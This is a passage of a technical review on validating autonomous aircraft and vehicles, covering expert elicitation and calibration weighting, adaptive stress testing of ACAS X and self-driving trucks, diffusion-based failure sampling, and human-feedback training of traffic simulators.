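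The argument for this indirect procedure is that people are better at comparing rare events than at estimating their probabilities. Seaver and Stillwell cite a 1978 experiment by Lichtenstein and colleagues, in which people could generally tell which of two events was more likely if one was at least twice as likely as the other, but were poor at estimating the ratio. In the lecture slides *Paired comparison methods*, van Dorp makes the related point that nobody is born with a feel for probabilities around one in a million.

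*Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment* (Comer, Seaver and colleagues, 1984), a follow-up study, weakened that case. In it, 19 instructors at a nuclear training company judged 35 operator tasks, both by comparing pairs and by estimating probabilities directly. The researchers tried two and four anchors, taken from a handbook, from simulator experiments and from the instructors' own direct estimates. The two methods were about equally consistent and agreed reasonably well with other sources, but Comer and colleagues preferred direct estimation because it was easier to apply and gave good results. The instructors had little confidence in their judgments. No record existed of how often operators made these errors, so nobody could check which method was more accurate.

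An anchor could fix λ in the air-taxi model too. Suppose engineers knew that pilots take the lower-scoring of two actions 2% of the time when the scores differ by 1. Setting 1/(1 + exp(λ)) to 0.02 gives λ = 3.9. The model would then predict that pilots take the lower-scoring action 1 time in 2,400 when the scores differ by 2. That prediction comes from the softmax formula, not from any observation. If the real figure were 1 in 500, no value of λ would fit both rates, so a second anchor among the rarer actions would be a useful check.

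Finding the anchors is the harder task. Records of helicopter landings could provide some, but for a different aircraft. Seaver and Stillwell considered a similar shortcut, anchoring operator errors to known death rates from various causes. They thought this could make the calibration questionable because the judges would have no expertise in those events.

### Asking for the numbers directly

If no anchors exist, engineers can ask experts to estimate the quantities directly, such as the number of steep approaches in the next 1,000 landings. The quality of such estimates varies widely between professions. According to the research that Seaver and Stillwell review, weather forecasters are very accurate. When they say there is a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Doctors and nurses also do well, though they tend to overestimate the chance of severe outcomes. Some studies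 found that bankers and stock analysts did no better than random guessing. Weather forecasters lost their accuracy when they made estimates outside their own field.

Roger Cooke's Classical Model, introduced in the 1980s, measures each expert's accuracy and weights their answers accordingly. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains that experts first answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each quantity, experts usually give three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

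With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, stray from that pattern at least as far as the expert being scored. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62. An overconfident expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, whose ranges missed half the answers, scores about 0.00014.

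Weighting by calibration alone would reward experts who give very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score that is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off get no weight. Information scores usually vary much less between experts than calibration scores do, so the overconfident expert in the example would get almost no weight, however narrow their ranges.

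*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes 45 experiments, and Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of them. But the researchers used the same seed questions and scoring formula to set the weights and to judge the results, which favours Cooke's method.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) avoids this by scoring simulated experts on new questions. With eight experts and 20 seed questions, plain performance weights reduced the error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Optimised weights gained little or nothing, and they gave almost all the weight to one or two of the eight experts. The result is encouraging for the plain weights, but the simulation draws the seed questions and the new ones from the same source, so experts who do well on the first tend to do well on the second.

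More seed questions would make the weights more reliable, but experts have limited time. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments. It also cites their view that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated.

For air taxis, choosing the questions is as difficult as choosing how many to ask. Engineers could ask a helicopter pilot how many of last year's 1,000 landings at a hospital were faster than 20 knots at 50 feet, then check the records. But the forecasters' results suggest that a pilot's good judgment about helicopters may not carry over to air taxis. According to the same comparison, questions about future events are better, so engineers could ask experts to predict the next month of flights at one of the few sites where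 air taxis already operate, and score the predictions afterward.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) does more to ensure that experts understand the question and have seen the same evidence. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe its steps in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Each expert studies the material and makes a private estimate. The experts then see one another's figures and discuss them with a moderator, to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. They don't have to agree, and each makes a second private estimate afterwards. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

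Murray and colleagues cite research by Hanea and colleagues in 2016 that found more accurate answers after this kind of discussion. Their own workshop, on the risk that criminals would use AI to write malware, had no true answers to check against, but it did show why discussion is useful. Opinions differed widely, and the organisers had to discard two experts' answers after later conversations showed that they had misread the question. In a session where an expert only clicks on one of two plots, such a misunderstanding might go unnoticed. For example, one pilot could take "more realistic" to mean more common, while another could take it to mean better flown.

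Direct methods take longer than the 15 minutes that Katz and colleagues estimate for their queries. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate that a typical study with three rounds of estimates takes three to four months, and note that a US risk assessment of five nuclear plants took several hundred experts and multiple years. An air-taxi study would need fewer numbers. Engineers could use comparisons to learn the shape of a landing, where experts' judgment of realism is useful. They could ask directly for the few quantities that the comparisons don't determine: the spread of starting speeds, the share of steep approaches, and the frequency of some recognisable departure from normal, from which they could calculate λ.

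### One distribution or several

Experts will disagree about these numbers, and engineers have to decide whether to combine their answers. Two experts in the steep-approach example might put the share of steep approaches at 1% and 5%, which gives failure rates of 1.99 and 5.95 in 100,000. Pooling the experts equally gives a share of 3% and a failure rate of 3.97 in 100,000, halfway between the two. This happens because the failure rate is a weighted sum, so averaging the weights averages the result.

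That holds only if engineers average the probabilities of scenarios. Averaging a model's settings can give a quite different result. If one expert's view implies λ = 1 and another's implies λ = 5, and two actions have scores that differ by 1, the lower-scoring action has an average probability of 13.8%. A model with the average λ of 3 would give it 4.7%. Similarly, if one expert expects air taxis to brake early and gently and another expects them to brake late and hard, averaging the learned weights may produce moderate braking that neither expects.

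Combining all the experts' answers in a single learning session would be worse. The sigmoid treats contradictory answers as mistakes by one person with one set of weights. After enough queries, the algorithm would converge on compromise weights with little remaining uncertainty, even though the experts disagreed.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) pools expert estimates in a way that preserves more of the uncertainty. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range, and a computer draws repeatedly from all the experts' distributions to produce a spread of possible risks. The spread is wide if the experts are individually unsure or if they disagree, so a reader who sees only the final curve can't tell which.

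The engineers can keep the difference between the experts visible by building one test distribution per expert and reporting a failure rate for each. They don't have to repeat the simulations, because they can reweight one set of results to match each expert's probabilities, as in importance sampling. The next step depends on the requirement. If the limit is 10 failures in 100,000, the system passes under both experts' figures, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the limit is 3, it passes under one and fails under the other. With only the pooled rate of 3.97, readers would see a failure but not that the decision depends on the share of steep approaches, which somebody should measure.

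If a regulator still needs one number, it is reasonable to pool the experts' rates and publish the separate rates alongside the result. The pool can weight experts by their performance on the seed questions if those questions resemble the real ones closely enough. The range between the lowest and highest expert's rates is not a margin of error, because experts who share a mistake can agree closely.

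## Searching for failures that could plausibly happen

When failures are rare, random simulation gives engineers few of them to study. An adversarial search steers the simulation towards failure instead. (Automated alignment audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke misbehaviour in another, are searches of a similar kind.)

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure so that the search avoids very unlikely ones. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) set out the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* and applied it to aircraft.

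### The most likely path to failure

Adaptive stress testing puts a learning algorithm, the searcher, in charge of the environment. At each time step, the searcher picks the disturbances, which are the things a simulator would normally draw at random, such as wind, sensor errors or another pilot's manoeuvres. The system under test reacts as it would in any simulation. If s₀, s₁ and so on are the successive states of the simulation, and x₀, x₁ and so on are the disturbances, the searcher tries to maximise

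p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)

on condition that the run ends in a failure. The product is the probability of the whole sequence, because the method assumes that each disturbance depends only on the current state.

The searcher learns from rewards. At every step before the end of a run, it receives log p(x | s). A run that ends in failure earns a fixed bonus, while a run that ends safely incurs a penalty equal to the miss distance, the closest the aircraft came to each other. Because logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum and every failure earns the same bonus, the failure with the highest total reward is also the most probable. Rarer disturbances lower the total more. With natural logarithms, a disturbance with a probability of 0.9 lowers it by about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 lowers it by about 4.6. The miss distance guides the searcher before it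 has found any failure, because passing 200 feet apart incurs a smaller penalty than passing 2,000 feet apart.

A small invented example shows how this works. An air taxi descending towards a pad is due to pass 250 feet above a helicopter, and a gap of less than 100 feet counts as a failure. In each of three time steps, the helicopter holds its altitude with probability 0.9, climbs gently by 100 feet with probability 0.09, or climbs sharply by 200 feet with probability 0.01. To avoid false alarms, the collision avoidance system ignores one gentle climb, but it warns the air taxi after a second one or after any sharp climb. The air taxi levels off one step after the warning, which adds 200 feet to the gap. With the bonus set to zero, five of the searcher's runs might look like this:

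| Helicopter's moves | Final gap | Sum of log-probabilities | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, hold, hold | 250 feet | −0.32 | −250.32 |
| Sharp climb, hold, hold | 250 feet | −4.82 | −254.82 |
| Hold, gentle climb, hold | 150 feet | −2.62 | −152.62 |
| Hold, gentle climb, gentle climb | 50 feet (failure) | −4.92 | −4.92 |
| Hold, hold, sharp climb | 50 feet (failure) | −4.82 | −4.82 |

An early sharp climb does not cause a failure, because the system has time to warn the air taxi. A gentle climb in the second step brings the aircraft closer, and another immediately after it causes a failure. A sharp climb in the last step also causes a failure, and it is the most probable sequence that does (0.0081, compared with 0.0073 for the two gentle climbs). The search would therefore report that the system cannot handle a sharp climb just before the aircraft pass.

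This example has only 27 possible sequences, but the encounters that Lee and colleagues simulated last up to 50 steps, with continuous choices at each. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching tree of sequences and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c × √(log N / n)

Here Q is the estimated reward from taking a branch, N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c is a constant. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried, so that it doesn't settle on the first thing that works.

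The method doesn't need access to the internals of the system under test. The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software with a hidden internal state. The searcher therefore chose seeds, which are numbers that initialize a random number generator, and the simulator turned each seed into a disturbance. The same seeds reproduce the same encounter, so the searcher could return to any earlier moment by replaying them.

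### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was still developing it. For encounters between two aircraft, Lincoln Laboratory's radar-based model supplied the starting positions and the probability of each manoeuvre. Simulated pilots always obeyed the system's advisories, responding five seconds after the first advisory and three seconds after each later one.

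The search found a near mid-air collision from 18 of 100 starting positions, with 2,000 runs for each position. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the search was designed to cause collisions. The search may also have missed failures from the other 82 positions.

Several of the collisions happened because of timing. The system issued a climb advisory to one aircraft, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. In other cases, a fast turn left too little time, or a pilot manoeuvred against the advisory before starting to comply. In some cases, the two aircraft were flying level and safely separated until one suddenly accelerated up or down towards the other. Most collisions had more than one cause.

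ACAS X could handle sudden manoeuvres by intervening earlier, but Lee and colleagues note that designers would have to weigh such rare cases against the extra alerts.

Searches with three aircraft found collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions and exposed a clearer design fault. The systems coordinate in pairs, agreeing which aircraft should go up and which should go down. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. But in some encounters all three received conflicting messages, so all three got the same instruction and none moved out of the way. The development team already knew about this problem, which is good evidence that the search can find real faults.

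### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

ACAS X was due to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners already carried. Regulators considering a replacement will want to know about any encounters that the old system handles better. Lee and colleagues looked for them with a differential form of adaptive stress testing, which runs two copies of an encounter from the same seeds, one with each system. The searcher gains reward if the new system fails and loses the same amount if the old one does. The total reward also includes the log-probabilities of both runs.

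They searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each. In 28 of these 27,000 paths, ACAS X had a near mid-air collision and TCAS did not. When they swapped the two systems, they found 39 paths in which only TCAS failed.

ACAS X tends to issue advisories later than TCAS does. This spares pilots unnecessary alerts, but it can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In several of the TCAS failures, the system reversed its advice. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times as the pilots responded to each instruction too late.

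The search found more failures for TCAS than for ACAS X, which Lee and colleagues found reassuring because earlier random simulations had also favoured ACAS X. But the counts are weak evidence of how much safer ACAS X is, because they depend on how well the search worked, and the 28 ACAS X failures came from only ten starting positions. Failure rates from large sets of simulated encounters are more informative. In about 6 million encounters from the Lincoln Laboratory model, near mid-air collisions occurred 21.8 times per 100,000 encounters with TCAS and 17.4 times with ACAS X.

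The standards body RTCA received those failure rates and accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. Lee and colleagues had reported their findings to the development team, and they say these contributed to the certification case. The search helped to explain the remaining risk, which the failure rates only measured.

### From aircraft to trucks

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their positions and speeds. The simple driving program ignored anyone not yet in the road, and the search exploited this to find collisions. When Koren and colleagues replaced tree search with a neural network, they found failures that were more likely to occur, and needed fewer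 simulation steps.

Commercial driving software is much harder to make fail. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) worked with Torc Robotics to test a self-driving truck system. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while the searcher adds errors to the truck's estimate of its position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, which shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 670 such runs would end in a collision. A searcher trained on 1,000 runs then caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 new ones. When the researchers moved the cut-in five metres closer or further away, the same searcher caused a collision every time.

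But these were not the most likely collisions. Nearly all of them followed the same pattern, a problem called mode collapse. A collision required the truck to perceive the other vehicle too far to the left, but the searcher first shifted the perceived position to the right, which was unnecessary and made the sequence less probable. A search algorithm can stop at a good enough failure and never find a more likely one.

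### When the probability model is wrong

Even a perfect search can give the wrong answer if its probabilities are wrong. In the helicopter example, suppose the true probability of a sharp climb is 0.005, half the assumed figure, and the probability of holding altitude is 0.005 higher than assumed. The most likely failure is then two gentle climbs in a row, with a probability of 0.0073, compared with 0.0041 for one sharp climb at the end. Designers who relied on the assumed figures would have worked on the less likely failure.

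Something similar affected the ACAS X results. In real flights, the system alerts pilots to nearby traffic before it tells them to manoeuvre, so they are less likely to turn or dive towards another aircraft. The simulation left out these early alerts. Lee and colleagues point out that sudden manoeuvres are therefore even rarer than their model predicted, although the model was based on a large set of radar records.

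Other studies have had to rely on people's choices. Lee and colleagues placed three aircraft evenly around a circle, flying towards its centre, and drew their speeds and altitudes uniformly from chosen ranges. Koren and colleagues set the pedestrian probabilities by hand, making small changes of speed more likely than swerves, and left a more realistic model to future work. Warner and colleagues took the truck's sensor errors from a requirement rather than from sensor measurements, and argue that any sensor meeting the requirement should be at least as safe as their tests suggest.

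This is a reasonable way to be cautious about the size of errors, but it doesn't show which failures are most likely. Adaptive stress testing usually treats errors at different moments as independent. If a sensor has a 16% chance of placing a vehicle at least one standard deviation too far left, the chance of 20 such errors in a row is about 1 in 10 quadrillion. But if a single fault, such as a misaligned camera, shifts all 20 readings together, the chance could be as high as 1 in 6. A search that assumes independence would rank this failure among the least likely.

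For air taxis, the probabilities could come from the stochastic policy that Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer proposed to derive from an expert's comparisons. The precision parameter λ matters less in this search than in estimating a failure rate. When λ rises from 3 to 5, the log-probability of an action that scores 1 below the best goes from −3.05 to −5.01, and that of an action that scores 2 below goes from −6.00 to −10.00. Both grow in magnitude by about two thirds, so the ranking of failure paths changes little even though each path becomes far less probable.

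Comparisons therefore seem better suited to guiding a search than to estimating a failure rate. The search would still inherit the expert's mistakes.

### Sampling the range of failures

The most likely failure may not represent most failures. In the original helicopter example, the most likely failing sequence is one sharp climb at the end, with a probability of 0.0081. But two gentle climbs also cause a failure if the second comes in the last step. Two sequences fit this pattern, and their combined probability is 0.0146, so a designer who saw only the top result would miss the more common kind of failure.

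Researchers have therefore tried to sample failures in proportion to their probability. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) did this for a simulated car crossing a junction with one other vehicle. They wanted to generate sequences of sensor errors that lead to a collision. Each sequence gives the errors in four quantities at each of 23 readings.

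A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples in many small steps. In training, a computer takes examples, gradually blurs them with noise, and teaches a neural network to reverse each step. Image generators learn from existing pictures, but Wang and colleagues had no collection of failures to learn from, so they built one up in rounds:

1. They drew 256 error sequences from the assumed sensor model, simulated each one and recorded how close the vehicles came.
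2. They trained the diffusion model on the results, then asked it for new sequences that would bring the vehicles closer.
3. They simulated these, set a new cut-off at the closest 10%, and trained the model again on all the sequences so far that met it.
4. They repeated this until the cut-off reached zero, which means a collision, or stopped improving.

To check the result, they ran random simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks. When the other vehicle came from the south, 707 million runs produced only 1,028 collisions, or about one in 690,000, while 21% of the diffusion model's error sequences caused a collision. The gain was much smaller when the vehicle came from the north, where 0.48% of the model's sequences caused a collision, about six times the random rate.

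The model also captured much of the variety of real failures. Wang and colleagues measured this with a coverage score from 0 to 1. The model scored between 0.78 and 0.90 for three of the four directions, but only 0.43 for vehicles from the west. An older technique, the cross-entropy method, scored lower wherever it found failures, and it found none for vehicles from the south. It fits one bell-shaped distribution to the failures, which works badly when they are widely scattered.

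They needed a separate model for each direction. In a follow-up paper, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) explain that a single model learned mostly about vehicles from the north, because collisions with them were much more common, and failed to capture the rest. They also reduced the sampler's 1,000 steps to one so that a car could anticipate possible collisions and plan around them while driving.

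Warner and colleagues tried a similar diffusion sampler on the commercial truck software. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs, far fewer than adaptive stress testing, and each collision cost about $0.52 in computing, compared with $0.02 for adaptive stress testing. But the collisions were more varied and came from much more probable errors. The errors' log-probabilities summed to −1,491 on average, similar to random errors, compared with −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. Nobody could check the sampler's coverage as Wang and colleagues did, because random simulation had found no truck collisions to compare with.

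### From searched failures to a failure rate

A search makes failures artificially common. If the engineers know by how much, they can correct for it with importance weighting, as in the earlier example of steep approaches. Suppose 50 of 1,000 searched scenarios end in failure, and the search was 1,000 times as likely to draw each of those 50 as the test distribution would have been. Each failure then gets a weight of 0.001, and the estimated failure rate is

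(50 × 0.001) / 1,000 = 0.00005,

or 5 in 100,000. Counting the failures without weights would give 5,000 in 100,000.

The estimate depends on accurate weights. If one of the 50 failures should have had a weight of 1 because the search did not make it more common, the total weight rises from 0.05 to 1.049 and the estimated failure rate rises to 105 in 100,000. That single scenario would then account for 95% of the estimate, and another batch of 1,000 might not contain one like it.

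Weighting cannot make up for failures that the search never draws. In the helicopter example, all the failing sequences together have a probability of 0.0248. A search that only produced the sharp climb in the last step could account for 0.0081 of that, about a third. The estimate would be too low, and repeated runs would not reveal the error because they would agree closely. Mode collapse is therefore more serious when estimating a failure rate than when looking for something to repair.

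Engineers also need to know how likely the search was to draw each scenario. Tree search returns the best path it found, which is not a random draw with a known probability. A diffusion model draws at random, but the probability of each sample is hard to compute because many chains of small steps can lead to it, and their probabilities must be added up. Engineers can use its samples to estimate what share of failures are of each kind, but not how often failures happen.

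### Trading difficulty against realism

Many recent generators of driving scenarios score difficulty and realism separately and let the user choose the balance, rather than aiming to find the most likely failure. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SAGE. It takes a neural network trained on recorded traffic to predict where vehicles will go, and retrains it to produce more dangerous behaviour.

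SAGE learns from pairs of trajectories in which a program, not a person, chose the preferred one. For each of 370 recorded scenes, the network proposed 32 trajectories for one vehicle. The program always preferred a trajectory that kept to the road layout over one that did not. For other pairs, it used a formula that rewarded danger and subtracted a penalty for unrealistic motion. An early collision earned the most points for danger, and a near miss earned fewer. The penalty covered very hard acceleration, sharp turns and spinning on the spot. The program discarded pairs with almost equal scores because they were of little use.

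The training step uses the same sigmoid that Katz and colleagues used for their expert's answers, but SAGE's pairs come from a formula and reflect only what its designers wrote into it. An expert's choices can show engineers something they didn't know about realistic behaviour.

Nie and colleagues trained one network mainly for danger and another mainly for realism. The user can blend their parameters in any proportion without further training. The table compares three blends with two other methods: CAT, which picks the predicted trajectory most likely to hit the car under test, and a hand-written rule that steers a vehicle into that car's path. The penalties in the table come from the tests with a replayed car.

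| Generator | Collisions with a replayed car | Collisions with a car that reacts | Penalty for unnatural behaviour | Penalty for crossing lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, most realistic | 16% | 11% | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, balanced | 50% | 14% | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, most dangerous | 76% | 28% | 1.43 | 1.08 |
| CAT | 95% | 30% | 8.94 | 9.08 |
| Hand-written rule | 100% | 66% | 2.80 | 7.72 |

At its most dangerous setting, SAGE caused almost as many collisions as CAT when the tested car could react, and SAGE's vehicles behaved much less strangely. A driving program trained on SAGE's scenarios collided in 16% of ordinary recorded scenes, compared with 23% for one trained without adversarial scenarios.

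The evidence for realism is weaker, because SAGE was trained to reduce the penalty for unnatural behaviour. Nie and colleagues also measured how far the generated speeds were from recorded ones, and SAGE did worse than CAT (8.1 compared with 7.2 at the most dangerous setting; lower is closer). They suggest that SAGE finds sensible but rare behaviour, but that doesn't explain why its speeds were further from the recorded ones at its most realistic setting (9.3) than at its most dangerous. The penalty applies to motion that looks wrong, so it is little guide to how often a manoeuvre occurs. Drivers' ratings of the generated scenarios would at least be a more independent check.

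A newer generator, ADV-0, also learns from pairs that a program has labelled. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) explains that it prefers whichever trajectory should give the driving program under test the lower score, so it can look for failures other than collisions, such as leaving the road. Its target is

probability of a trajectory ∝ probability in ordinary traffic × exp(−driving score / τ)

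A large τ keeps the generated traffic close to ordinary traffic, and a small τ concentrates on the worst cases. Unlike SAGE's formula, this formula explicitly includes the frequency of behaviour. But the user still chooses τ, so the share of dangerous scenarios in the output depends on that choice rather than on how often they happen on the road.

### Are the failures contrived?

Critics of adversarial search object that it produces collisions nobody could have prevented. The truck tests partly support this, since avoiding four of the diffusion sampler's nine collisions would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a collision count means little unless it separates unavoidable collisions from those caused by the system's mistakes.

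They propose a test based on a United Nations vehicle regulation that describes how a careful and competent driver would respond. A collision counts against the system only if a model of such a driver would have avoided it in the same situation. Their generator, CARS, aims to produce such collisions. On city streets, 88.7% of its collisions met this standard, about twice the share for the best rival generator. With two other driver models, the shares were 79.7% and 97.1%. The share fell to 57.5% at roundabouts, where vehicles approach from the side and braking alone is less likely to prevent a crash.

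An avoidable collision can still be extremely unlikely. Lee and colleagues examined the 28 encounters in which only ACAS X failed and concluded that all would be rare in operation.

Still, the objection supports checking the results more than it supports relying on random simulation. Random runs found no collisions for ACAS X or the truck software within the time available, so designers had no failures to examine. Finding a fault like the one in three-aircraft coordination is worth the work of sorting through a few dozen strange encounters.

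## Human judgments of realism in driving simulation

Almost anyone with a driving licence can judge whether an encounter in road traffic is believable, and researchers use these judgments in two ways. Some train a simulator on drivers' choices so that it generates more convincing traffic. Others leave the simulator or scenario generator unchanged and ask drivers to rate its output. Unlike air taxis, road traffic also has plenty of recordings to check the judgments against.

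### Training a simulator on drivers' choices

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2023) describes TrafficRLHF, a method for training a traffic simulator the way developers train chatbots on human feedback. People choose between a model's outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers use those predictions to train the model further.

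The simulator was CTG, a diffusion model that generates the movements of every vehicle in a scene. Users can add guidance, such as avoiding collisions or driving to a given point. Cao and colleagues worked in five steps:

1. They took 500 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recorded in two cities. CTG generated five versions of each scene, with guidance against collisions.
2. A labeller watched videos of the five versions and picked the most realistic one, or rejected them all.
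3. Each pick produced four pairs, in which the chosen version beat each of the others. If the labeller rejected all five, the recorded scene took the place of the winner.
4. A neural network, the reward model, learned to give the winner of each pair a higher score. It used the same sigmoid formula as the air-taxi method.
5. They retrained CTG on its original objective plus a small multiple of the reward model's score. Keeping the original objective stops the simulator from chasing a high score at the expense of everything else.

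A neural network can pick up features that nobody thought to list, unlike the air-taxi method's weighted sum of three quantities, but it can also overfit. As Cao and colleagues added labelled samples, the reward model's accuracy soon levelled off and then became more erratic, so they used a version trained on only 200 samples.

They tested the retrained simulator on 100 other scenes, running each for ten seconds. They measured the share of vehicles that collided or left the road, and how far the simulated driving deviated from recorded driving. The deviation is how far the simulated histograms of forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk would have to shift to match the recorded ones, so zero would be a perfect match.

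| Guidance | Collided or left road, before | After | Deviation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 27.1% | 5.4% | 0.569 | 0.376 |
| Stay on the road | 45.5% | 21.4% | 0.501 | 0.392 |
| Keep to a target speed | 17.9% | 15.6% | 0.855 | 0.732 |
| Obey a speed limit | 16.5% | 15.2% | 0.359 | 0.361 |
| Reach a goal waypoint | 38.7% | 34.1% | 0.564 | 0.734 |

The largest improvement came with guidance against collisions, the setting also used to produce the labellers' videos. With a goal waypoint, fewer vehicles crashed or left the road, but their movements ended up 30% further from recorded driving. A simulator can therefore have fewer crashes and still become less like real traffic in other ways. Cao and colleagues suspect that the pull towards the waypoint outweighs the reward model.

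The deviation measure is the best evidence that the labels helped, because it doesn't depend on them. Cao and colleagues also report that the reward model's penalty fell from 13.21 to 3.7, but the retraining was designed to reduce that penalty. They did not ask people whether the retrained traffic looked better.

The reward model trained on human judgments of CTG's output also reduced crashes and deviation in two other simulators, BITS and TrafficGen. For TrafficGen, the share of vehicles that collided or left the road fell from 39% to 22%. It fell to 18% when people judged TrafficGen's own output instead.

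### What happens to the crashes

Cutting the share of vehicles that crash or leave the road from 27.1% to 5.4% is progress, but in a scene with 20 vehicles, about one would still crash or leave the road every ten seconds.

This kind of training could make a simulator less useful for safety testing by removing too many crashes, because nothing in the procedure stops it at the right number. Real collisions are so rare that a faithful set of 2,500 versions would most likely contain none, so the labellers were right to reject almost any they saw. But the reward model learns from these rejections only that collisions lower the score, so the highest-scoring simulator would have none. Testing in that simulator would not reveal that a driverless car brakes too late when two vehicles collide ahead of it.

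Asking for the single most realistic version adds to the problem. A labeller may think a rear-end collision at a junction is perfectly believable, but will still pick a version in which everyone stops in time. Asking whether each version could happen would distinguish a believable crash from an absurd one, such as a car swerving into a wall for no reason.

Cao and colleagues say that anyone with driving experience can label scenes after a short introduction, but they don't report how many people labeled scenes or how often the labelers agreed. Ordinary drivers can judge ordinary traffic reasonably well because they see it every day, but they have very little experience of serious crashes. At the New York taxis' rate of serious crashes, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years would have about one per 270 such lifetimes. Crash investigators know much more about how collisions unfold,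 but they see only the drives that ended in one, so they too would need statistics to say how often collisions happen.

### Letting the recordings choose

People are also slow at judging busy scenes. Tian and Goel had five people rank 500 pairs of simulated scenes by realism. The average time per pair rose from 0.7 seconds with one road user to 9.8 seconds with 20 and 42.1 seconds with 80. From this limited study, they estimate that one person would need 633 days to rank all the pairs in their training data. TrafficRLHF needed far fewer labels. If picking the best of five versions takes as long as four paired comparisons, one person could label 500 scenes of 20 vehicles in about five and a half hours.

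Tian and Goel avoided the labelling by ranking simulated scenes by how closely they matched recordings. Their simulator generated 64 versions of each recorded scene, and a program compared each version with the recording on five features: collisions, distance from the road's edge, distance from other road users, speed, and how hard the vehicles' controls were used. Collisions had ten times the weight of speed. For each scene, they paired the 16 closest versions, as winners, with the 16 furthest, as losers.

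Training on these pairs raised the simulator's score on Waymo's realism benchmark from 0.721 to 0.739. Nearly all the gain was in the measures of position on the road, while the score for speed and acceleration hardly changed. When the program instead ranked versions by how far each vehicle was from its recorded position, the overall score fell to 0.714. One likely reason is that a car can end up far from its recorded position just by taking a different turning, even though a human judge would see that both turnings are realistic.

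Training on an average of half a preference pair per scene made the simulator less realistic, and only larger amounts of preference data improved it. Tian and Goel think the simulator was exploiting gaps in the preference data. A simulator trained on a few hundred human choices could have the same problem.

They also tested the effect of always ranking the recording above anything the simulator generates, as TrafficRLHF does whenever a labeller rejects all five versions. A network trained to tell recordings from generated scenes learned to rely on how smooth the paths were, because people drive smoothly and the simulator's vehicles did not. It gave a sensible scene with slightly zigzag paths a 19% chance of being preferred by people, and a smoother scene with unnatural behaviour an 88% chance. Cao and colleagues don't say how often their labellers rejected every version, so it is unclear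 how far their reward model also relies on smoothness.

Ranking generated scenes by how closely they match recordings also gives crashes a low rank. Recorded scenes almost never contain a collision, so a generated version that does will be far from its recording, and the heavy weight on collisions increases that distance. But an engineer with recordings can at least check the result, for example by comparing how often simulated and real drivers brake hard or pass close to each other, and can take the crash rate from accident statistics. Someone who trains an air-taxi simulator on a pilot's choices has neither recordings nor accident statistics.

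### Asking drivers to rate the result

Researchers who build scenario generators often ask people to rate the output. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports such ratings for ScenGE, in which a language model generates a threat and an algorithm then moves the surrounding traffic to make it worse. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings for a generator based on Stein variational gradient descent, which shifts the starting positions of other road users towards more dangerous ones while keeping them spread out. In *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), people rated still images of roads into which an image editor had inserted unusual objects, such as a deer or a fallen ladder.

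| Study | Judges | Material | What they rated | Real scenes | Rating out of 5 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (ScenGE) | 30 licensed drivers | 40 videos | Plausibility; danger | None reported | 4.765; 4.934 | Not reported |
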